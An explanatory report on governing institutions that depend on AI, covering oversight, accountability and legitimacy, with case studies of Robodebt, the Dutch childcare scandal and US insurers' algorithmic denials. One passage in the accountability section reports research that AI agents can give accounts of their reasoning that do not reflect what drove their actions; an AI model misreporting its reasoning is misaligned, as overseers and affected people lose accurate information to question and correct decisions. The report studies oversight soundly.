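# Governing institutions that rely on AI

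## What it means for an institution to depend on AI

Public agencies, courts, banks, insurers and hospitals make decisions for other people, such as who receives a pension, whose loan is approved and which patient waits. They now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare many of these decisions and to make or carry out some of them. Research on how to govern these institutions draws on law, public administration, political philosophy and studies of how people work with machines. The main question is what an institution needs to stay competent, answer for what it does and keep its right to decide when software does much of the deciding.

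An institution here is an organisation that has standing offices and rules, outlasts the people who staff it, and makes decisions that bind, or at least burden, people outside it. Social scientists also use the word more widely, for practices such as marriage or property, but this report does not.

### Using AI and depending on it

Most governments already use AI somewhere. Around 70% of countries report using it to improve their internal processes, according to *Governing with AI*, a policy brief on public administration by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues. The AI inventories of US federal agencies contain thousands of entries. These counts reveal little about how much an institution depends on AI. A better test is what happens when someone switches the system off.

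An AI-dependent institution is one that, if it lost its AI systems, could not do its work to its usual standard, or could do so only after a long delay. Using AI does not by itself make an institution dependent. Canada's federal government used an AI platform to translate and summarise the 11,000 submissions to a consultation on its AI strategy, but without it, civil servants would presumably have read the submissions themselves and reported later. A tax office would be dependent if it had let its assessors go and its remaining staff had never assessed a return by hand. If its AI systems were switched off, returns would pile up because nobody there could process them.

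Failures of ordinary computing have already disrupted institutions. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, including some in hospitals and emergency services. In 2025 a fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service disabled 647 government systems and, according to Régis and colleagues, cut citizens off from essential services for weeks. Neither was a failure of AI, but both show that governments can discover how dependent they are by accident, because recovery plans are often incomplete or untested.

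Whether an office can work without its AI system depends on how long the outage lasts and when it happens. Many offices would survive an afternoon, but far fewer would survive a year. An office that could return to manual work in its first year with a system may be unable to in its fifth, after the experienced staff have retired.

Dependence is not a fault in itself. Hospitals depend on electricity, and the sensible response is a generator. But electricity has no influence on which patient a doctor treats first. An AI system shapes the content of decisions, so a spare copy of the system does not settle whether the decisions are any good or who answers for them. (A few scholars go much further and hold that AI is incompatible with institutions altogether.)

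### Capacity and oversight

Institutional capacity means the staff, skills, money, data and legal powers an institution needs to do its work and to check and change the systems it uses. An institution can easily get better at its work while becoming less able to check and change its systems. For example, an agency that buys a good eligibility system may process more claims than ever but understand its own decisions less well. According to Régis and colleagues, this happens because private firms outbid the state for people with AI skills, so knowledge collects among the vendors. Officials end up relying on a vendor's assessment of its own product because they lack the documentation or audit trail to make one themselves. The eventual result is supplier dependence, which means relying on an outside company's AI that the institution can neither replace quickly nor change itself.

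Oversight is any arrangement in which someone with the power to intervene checks what an institution or its AI systems do. The overseer may be inside the institution, such as a supervisor or internal auditor, or outside it, such as a regulator or court. An analyst who watches a dashboard but can't stop anything is not providing oversight. The power to intervene is also not enough by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper that clarifies the vocabulary of human involvement, point out that a person in the right position also needs the ability, information and authority to be effective.

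### Accountability

Accountability requires someone to explain their conduct, whereas oversight can take place without any explanation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, meaning an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

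Suppose a housing office stops a man's benefit because a model has flagged his claim, and he takes the office to a tribunal.

- **Information.** The office has to tell the tribunal what it did and why: which records it used, which rule it applied, who signed.
- **Questioning.** The tribunal can press the point. Were the records really his? Did anyone look at them before the payments stopped?
- **Judgment with consequences.** The tribunal finds for or against the office, which may have to repay him, change its procedure or discipline someone.

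Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because that possibility, even if nobody ever uses it, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He interprets consequences broadly, to include bad publicity and a veto over the decision. An ombudsman who can only expose a wrong and leave parliament to act on it may still be part of an accountability arrangement. A public register of government algorithms is useful, but it provides accountability only if a particular body examines it and demands answers.

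AI makes each step harder. The office cannot provide the necessary information if it cannot reconstruct why the model flagged the claim. Asking the system may not help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes, in a review of research on human oversight, that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can give accounts of their reasoning that do not reflect what drove their actions. Questioners then have little reliable information to examine. And a model cannot repay money or resign, so the institution and its people have to bear the consequences, however much of the work the model did.

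This process often starts with an appeal, through which an affected person can have a decision re-examined and reversed. Régis and colleagues cite a count of only 35 countries with frameworks for redress when a government AI system harms someone. Even a working appeal may correct one person's case and leave everyone else's unchanged, unless some forum also examines the system behind the decision.

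### Legitimacy

An institution can be competent and answer every question and still face the objection that it has no right to decide the matter. This is the problem of legitimacy, a word with two senses that people often confuse. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an institution is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it actually has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains the difference using the idea of effective authority, which a body can have when it claims the right to command and enough people go along with it, even if the claim is false. So a survey that finds the public content with an AI system doesn't settle whether the system is legitimate in the normative sense. The public may also be mistaken when it rejects a system.

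In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) builds on earlier work by Fritz Scharpf and distinguishes three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when citizens vote, make demands and have representatives. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process that turns demands into decisions, including whether officials are accountable, files are open and the people concerned have access. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problem. Lawfulness belongs with throughput legitimacy, since an official who follows a fair routine without the legal power to do so has not followed a proper procedure.

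The case for letting AI decide usually rests on results. It has a philosophical precedent in Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. If a model judges disability claims more accurately than officials do, Raz's view offers at least an argument for deferring to it. But many philosophers deny that good results are enough. On accounts that descend from Rousseau, a decision binds people because they had an equal part in making it, and greater accuracy doesn't give them that part. Scharpf thought both participation and results necessary. Schmidt adds that a change in any one of her three sources of legitimacy (participation, results and procedure) affects the other two, for better or worse, so an agency that gains accuracy by using a model nobody can question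 may weaken the legitimacy of its procedures. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, find that algorithms in government challenge all three.

This literature developed from the study of states. An insurer's or a bank's right to make decisions comes partly from contracts and a licence, and participation matters less than it does for a state. Customers still have a claim to lawful procedure and a decent result.

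### Three positions for the human

Institutions that worry about any of this usually respond by putting a person somewhere in the process, and where they put that person makes a large difference.

A person may approve each decision, which engineers call "human in the loop", or monitor the system and intervene, which they call "human on the loop". Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate, because no decision comes out without the human's contribution. They compare the second to a switch, because the system produces decisions by default and the human can stop or change them. The two roles can look nearly identical on a screen, but if the officer does nothing, no decisions go out under approval, while all of them go out under monitoring.

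In the remaining position, a person is further from individual decisions, setting goals and limits before the system runs, then reviewing overall figures such as error rates, complaints and costs, and adjusting the system. This combines what Baum and Laux call anticipatory and asynchronous control. It can change later decisions but cannot correct one that has already taken effect. European guidance uses a related term, "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains as keeping ultimate authority with people even when the AI acts autonomously. Different authors' labels do not match well, so the plain descriptions are safer.

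One person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous car, the driver approves lane changes and can override the choice of route, but cannot step in when the car brakes in an emergency. Somebody can, however, set the braking thresholds in advance.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that human approval of each decision is the current default, and many expect a move towards monitoring. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at first, then a gradual release as confidence in the system grows. Whether that is reasonable depends on the basis for the confidence. Spanish police followed the risk score of an algorithm for gender-based violence in 95% of cases, which Régis and colleagues treat as a sign of over-reliance. It might be, or the scores might have been mostly right.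 Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even against other evidence, produces the same record of agreement as a good system, so a low rate of overrides cannot by itself justify removing the human.

### The cost of deciding and the cost of checking

Even a conscientious reviewer can struggle to keep up with an AI system's decisions, because each one costs almost nothing to produce but still takes skilled attention to examine properly. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the result, in which a reviewer remains formally assigned while the practical capacity to examine the system's work gradually disappears.

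An imaginary benefits office, with invented figures, issues 2,000 AI-prepared decisions a month at 10 cents each. A proper review takes half an hour. Each reviewer costs $50 an hour and has 125 hours a month to review decisions. The number of decisions then grows tenfold.

| | Before | Tenfold volume, same staff | Tenfold volume, full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
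| Cost of AI | $200 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Reviewers | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Reviewer hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of review | $50,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Review time per decision | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |

For an extra $1,800, the office can produce ten times the decisions. Checking them as before would take another $450,000 a month and 72 more trained people. If the office keeps its eight reviewers, they can give every case three minutes or give a tenth of the cases the full half hour. If 2% of decisions are wrong, errors rise from 40 a month to 400. Reviewers who examine a random tenth will come across about 40 of them, and the other 360 will go out. If one person in twenty appeals and each appeal takes two hours, appeals alone will need 2,000 hours, twice what the whole team has.

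The office has also become dependent on the AI. If a claim takes an hour to process by hand, switching the AI off would once have left staff with 2,000 hours of work, which overtime and borrowed staff might just have covered. It would now leave them with 20,000 hours.

A random sample of 2,000 cases can estimate a 2% error rate to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, whether the office issues 20,000 decisions or two million. The office can therefore measure how well the system performs without checking more cases as its caseload grows, which is a good argument for reviewing totals. Giving each case individual attention, however, takes more work as the caseload grows. An accurate estimate of how many people received wrong decisions does nothing for the 360 who did, unless the office uses it to fix the system or to find them.

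Another response is to let machines do more of the checking. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, observes that companies often budget for AI licences before verification, so the backlog moves to the reviewers. It predicts that firms will respond by automating low-risk checks and saving human attention for high-risk ones. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more worried. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls steeply, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall, so a growing class of work becomes cheap to automate and too expensive to check. They warn that using AI to verify AI gives false confidence because the two may share blind spots. Their paper is theoretical and has no measurements to support this warning, and how far blind spots overlap presumably differs from system to system.

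Staff may also have sensible reasons to check AI's work less than the institution needs. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also bears 0.3 of each unit of the worker's effort. If the task takes 2.5 units of effort by hand, doing it that way nets the worker 2.0 and the institution 6.75. Delegating without checking raises the worker's net to 3.1, because it removes the effort, but lowers the institution's to 4.9.

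Whether a worker checks the AI's output depends on how good they are at checking. In the model, a worker who spots few errors (0.15 on the model's scale of ability) rationally skips checking, because any check would take more effort than it is worth. With the same tool and incentives, a worker with an ability of 1 checks thoroughly, succeeds about 80% of the time and raises the institution's value to about 8.5. The parameters are assumptions, so the figures prove nothing about real offices, but oversight in the model can be bad even when workers are neither lazy nor biased. An institution can't tell whether it has gained or lost by adopting AI unless it knows how well its staff can check the output.

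*AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes asking which accountability mechanisms would grow with an AI system if its use grew a hundredfold. Someone has to review the extra decisions, and someone has to be able to stop the system, investigate a failure and answer to the person it hurt.

### How far the cases reach

The nine cases ahead come from government, insurance, banking, medicine, defence and the AI laboratories. Each was chosen for what it can show about capacity, oversight or legitimacy, so the cases help show how things go wrong or right but are poor evidence of how often they do.

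Several of the cases in this report involve systems that engineers would not now call advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging, banks developed their checking rules around conventional statistical models, and the evidence from aviation concerns autopilots. Applying each case to present systems therefore requires its own argument. Lessons about legal authority, or about reviewers with too little time, probably carry over because they concern the institution more than the software, but error rates do not. A fixed formula also makes the same mistake in every similar case, so one successful challenge can expose all of them, whereas a language model's mistakes may vary between similar cases.

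The older cases may well understate how hard it is to oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person supervising a predictive model had one output to judge, such as a risk score, while a person supervising an agent faces a fast stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, along with approval prompts that people soon stop reading. They connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own reports. Better systems could also reduce the number of errors people have to catch. But fewer errors do not make the remaining ones easier to see, and a reviewer who meets an error in one of every thousand cases gets less practice at spotting errors than a reviewer who meets one in every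 fifty.

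## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the limits of legal authority

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019, many of whom owed nothing. The software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It divided a person's earnings evenly over the fortnights of a year and compared the result with what the person had declared. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, noted that it "was not technically an AI system".

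The scheme matters for institutions that use AI because its software produced debts for which the agency had no legal basis. Government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began, but it still took about five years to stop. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated under Catherine Holmes and reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted.

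### How the scheme raised a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. A mismatch used to be a reason to investigate. Each year officers took the 20,000 or so files that looked most like overpayments, checked them, contacted the recipients and, where necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt the mismatch itself became the evidence. The process had five steps:

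1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each recipient.
2. Software compared this figure with the income the recipient had declared.
3. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or simply agreed with it, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.
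5. Where the averaged income for a fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, the department treated the difference as a debt. It could add a 10% penalty, call in debt collectors and take the person's tax refund.

The third and fourth steps moved the burden of proof from the department to the individual, who now had to show that they did not owe money, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. Staff also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

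In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017, it had decided 76% of cases that way, affecting 99,404 people.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. The benefit, at rates invented for this example, is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight.

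| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$125 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525, and the penalty raises it to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. If she had logged on and correctly confirmed that she earned A$26,000 that year, the software would have used her answer to support the false debt without warning her.

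If her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the same software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, so whether she received a demand could depend on how a former employer had filled in a tax form.

### Why the debts had no legal basis

A public agency has only the powers that the law gives it. Australia's Social Security Act 1991 tied benefits to a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they were short of money. An overpayment could create a debt, but the department needed evidence of the overpayment. An annual average is almost no evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, unless they earned the same amount throughout. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*,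 explains that the department had no probative evidence for its decisions, which made them "irrational" in the legal sense.

The scheme had legal problems besides the averaging. The letters told people "You need to tell us", but the department did not issue them under any of the statutory provisions that would have obliged people to answer. Charging the penalty required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, and the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it.

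A law that allowed computers to make welfare decisions would not have fixed any of these problems. An officer who raised a debt from the same average would also have acted unlawfully, as officers did in 2015 in a manual version of the scheme. Whether a computer may make a decision and whether that decision meets the law's requirements are separate legal questions. An agency that automates decisions must answer both. To answer the second, it needs someone to compare the program's rules with the statute line by line before the program runs.

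### The size of the scheme

The government planned to start with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. When the online system opened fully in September 2016, the department went from conducting about 20,000 reviews a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. By the end of the scheme, it had raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to figures Carney takes from the Royal Commission's report.

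The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people who had paid, and cancelled what others still owed. The Royal Commission's overview gives A$1.751 billion as the amount written off, but Carney describes it as the total repaid or written off, which fits better with the government's later totals.

### How each check failed

In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 minute to the minister, Scott Morrison, recorded the department's view that the scheme would need a change in the law. He signed it, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved the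 scheme on that basis.

The department later received better legal advice, including a draft in August 2018 in which the law firm Clayton Utz said that it could not determine entitlement by averaging income. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. Lawyers can tell an agency that it is breaking the law, but they cannot stop it if it can ignore their advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on the need for legislation, and that agencies either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

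People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation, so it was hard to know what to challenge. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt on its own. The department disagreed but did not appeal, which would have risked an authoritative ruling. It recalculated the debts of people who won, as the tribunal directed, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the reasoning in one successful appeal was of little help to later appellants. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the significant decisions and making senior officials aware of them.

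The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services supplied new in-house advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. It did not supply the 2014 advice until the Ombudsman pressed for it, and officials then said the process had since changed, which was untrue. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law.

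The Ombudsman's report was arguably worse than no investigation, because ministers and officials cited it for the next two years against anyone who questioned the scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and another 928,751 afterwards, so about four-fifths took place after newspapers had widely reported false debts. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. An overseer who relies on an agency's own account of its software has little protection if that account is false.

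The old process gave compliance officers a chance to notice that a debt made no sense. The online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the Royal Commission (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). Managers told officers to send callers back to the website. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared her doubts but felt he had no time. Other public servants said they felt silenced, and some left. The Royal Commission recommended consulting front-line staff when designing new programmes, though consultation alone would not have given staff the power to stop a programme.

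The government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. In December 2016 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, warned on television that people with debts might "end up in prison". When the false debts became public, ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the system had not changed. Ministers should have answered to parliament for the scheme, but they had relied on it for both budget savings and a political message.

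Litigation finally led the government to change the scheme. In the first of two Federal Court cases in 2019, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero in the hope of ending the proceedings before a judge could rule. But the case also led the department to ask the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September he concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government settled the second case, *Amato*, accepted a court declaration to the same effect, and announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

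### Compensation and findings against officials

The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The claimants returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval (TRT World, *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*). Legal and administrative costs could bring that to A$548 million. The total usually cited, A$2.4 billion, includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as compensation, so much of it is money the government should never have claimed.

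Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the anti-corruption commission argued that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and had no power to impose sanctions. It opened an investigation in April 2025, after Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter.

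The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. These are findings on the balance of probabilities, not criminal convictions, and the commission referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions would be inadmissible at trial. The commission also noted that the government had since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

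### Australian law in late 2026

Reform of automated decisions has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework that would let people seek review of an automated decision and read a plain explanation of how the process works, and would give independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023, the government accepted every recommendation in full or in principle, except for a closing suggestion about Cabinet secrecy, and promised a comprehensive framework.

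Three years later, the government still had no bill. In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In early November it had still not said when a draft would appear, the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức reported in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September, and it was still before the House of Representatives in November. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer review. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments. It would regulate automation that other laws permit, without creating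 a new power to automate.

Meanwhile, the government has been extending its use of automation. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has set older people's level of home care from information that human assessors collect. Assessors cannot override it, even when a person's health has clearly worsened and the tool assigns less support than before. The department had received 834 requests for internal review when a Senate inquiry examined the tool. The Senate has passed a bill to restore assessors' professional judgment, but iTnews reported that the lower house had not passed it. A separate bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include discretionary decisions.

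Legal authority is a limited safeguard because Parliament can authorise a bad tool. If it had changed the law in 2015 to permit averaging, Robodebt might have been lawful, but the woman in the example would still have faced a demand for money she had every reason to think was hers. Carney concludes that Australia's reforms have restored adequate ways to pursue individual grievances but do much less about harm that a whole system causes.

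### The Dutch scandal, and whether automation was to blame

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Here some of the software did learn from data. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes a risk model that used past applications to score new ones. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores.

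The demands were ruinously large because the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over minor errors, a reading the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. The model instead influenced who came under scrutiny. It directed checks disproportionately towards people without Dutch nationality and those on low incomes, and neither the families nor the officials could see why. Many other families came under suspicion through ordinary investigations of childcare agencies, so the model cannot explain the whole scandal.

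A risk model also raises a legal difficulty that Robodebt did not. A debt notice is a decision that someone can challenge, but a score that selects a family for checking may not be. Carney's definition of automated decision-making excludes systems that only assist a human decision, so a law based on it could fail to cover the Dutch model. The Australian Senate committee's broader definition, in Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, includes automated fact-finding that may influence a decision, and would probably cover the model.

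Some scholars object that blaming automation excuses the people responsible too easily. Paul Henman argued in 2025 that Robodebt was "not a techno-failure", and Nataliya Ilyushina similarly argues in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that people failed to judge what the machine could do. Much of the evidence supports them. Ministers wanted savings, officials concealed legal advice, and the manual version of Robodebt relied on the same unlawful average. In the Netherlands, a harsh reading of the law would have ruined families however the tax authority had selected them. Adding a reviewer would not have been enough in either country, since the Dutch officials were reviewers, and reviewers are prone to automation bias.

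The objection does much less to explain how many people the schemes harmed. Robodebt's projected savings depended on removing officers from most cases, so automation was part of the policy from the start. The officers were expensive because they asked employers what a person had actually earned, which was also how they found mistakes. Over its life the scheme conducted about 1.15 million reviews, which would have taken about 57 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year.

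## Health insurers and human sign-off on algorithmic denials

Unlike Robodebt, which removed officers from most decisions, US health insurers have generally kept a clinician involved, at least for refusals. Patients have sued over whether that clinician really decides anything.

Insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, known as prior authorisation, so that the insurer can check whether the treatment is medically necessary and covered. Much of the public evidence about it comes from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the cover, and 99% of members need approval for some services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers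 Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). These insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total.

An insurer's software may predict how many days of care a patient will need, compare the codes on a bill with a list, or check a request against coverage rules. Some systems approve requests automatically. When the insurer intends to refuse a request, it usually has a clinician sign the denial, often a doctor with the title of medical director.

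### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict for patients who need care after a hospital stay. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care they should need, according to an advocacy newsletter, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

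Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care, although its insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise" because it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

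No court has yet decided who is right. The trial judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose information including the tool's development goals, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, the work of the company's internal AI Review Board, and records of how the company assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action.

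According to the court's summary, a Senate investigation's October 2024 report confirmed that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict tool in 2019. UnitedHealth introduced the two together, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase. naviHealth also refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth has given the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either type of request, so the contractor evidently could refuse a great deal of care without the tool.

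### Cigna's bulk denials

Another insurer, Cigna, used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked whether Cigna's policy accepted the treatment for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim went to a medical director to approve the refusal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, after the news organisation ProPublica reported on its PxDx process. They allege that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes this. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that PxDx sped up approvals and that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before agreeing to a refusal. In its answer to the lawsuit,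 Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because the plan's plain language required the director to make it. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling establishes what the promise meant but not what Cigna's doctors did.

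But the same ruling dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves, because they had not identified terms in their plans that covered the treatments they wanted. Cigna also gave evidence, which the plaintiffs could not rebut, that PxDx had never handled the claims of three of the six. The surviving case is therefore mostly about procedure. Cigna could have broken its promise about who would decide claims even if every refusal was correct, unlike in Robodebt, where the debts would have been unlawful whoever had raised them.

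The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides proposed in August 2026, would give them until March 2027 to argue about whether the case can become a class action. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### Authority without a real choice

The doctor in either process is formally what Baum and Laux call a "gate" and can formally disagree with the software. Whether the doctor's sign-off is a real check depends on their working conditions.

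If the figures alleged against Cigna are right, its doctors spent a total of 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Most mismatches between two codes probably don't need five minutes, as Cigna could argue. But a doctor is there to catch the cases where the clinic entered the wrong code or the patient's condition is unusual, and can find them only by looking beyond the codes.

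Targets can keep staff from disagreeing with the tool even when they have time to review a case. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the goal applied to a caseload of 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, staff would have 20 extra days for the whole group, and two patients who each needed ten more days would use them up. Staff working under that goal have a personal reason to agree with the tool, however good their judgment is.

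Reviewers also need to know why the tool produced its result. A doctor who sees only "17 days" can't tell whether the prediction already accounts for the patient living alone at the top of a staircase. If it does, adding days for that reason would count the same fact twice. The Minnesota court's orders do not settle what naviHealth's reviewers could see.

These conditions reinforce one another and can reduce human sign-off to a formality, with refusals going out by default. This can happen even without automation bias, since a sceptical doctor with a second per case and a target to meet would sign much the same refusals as one who trusted the algorithm. The next section, on the European Union's oversight rule, covers experiments on automation bias.

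### Medicare's WISeR model

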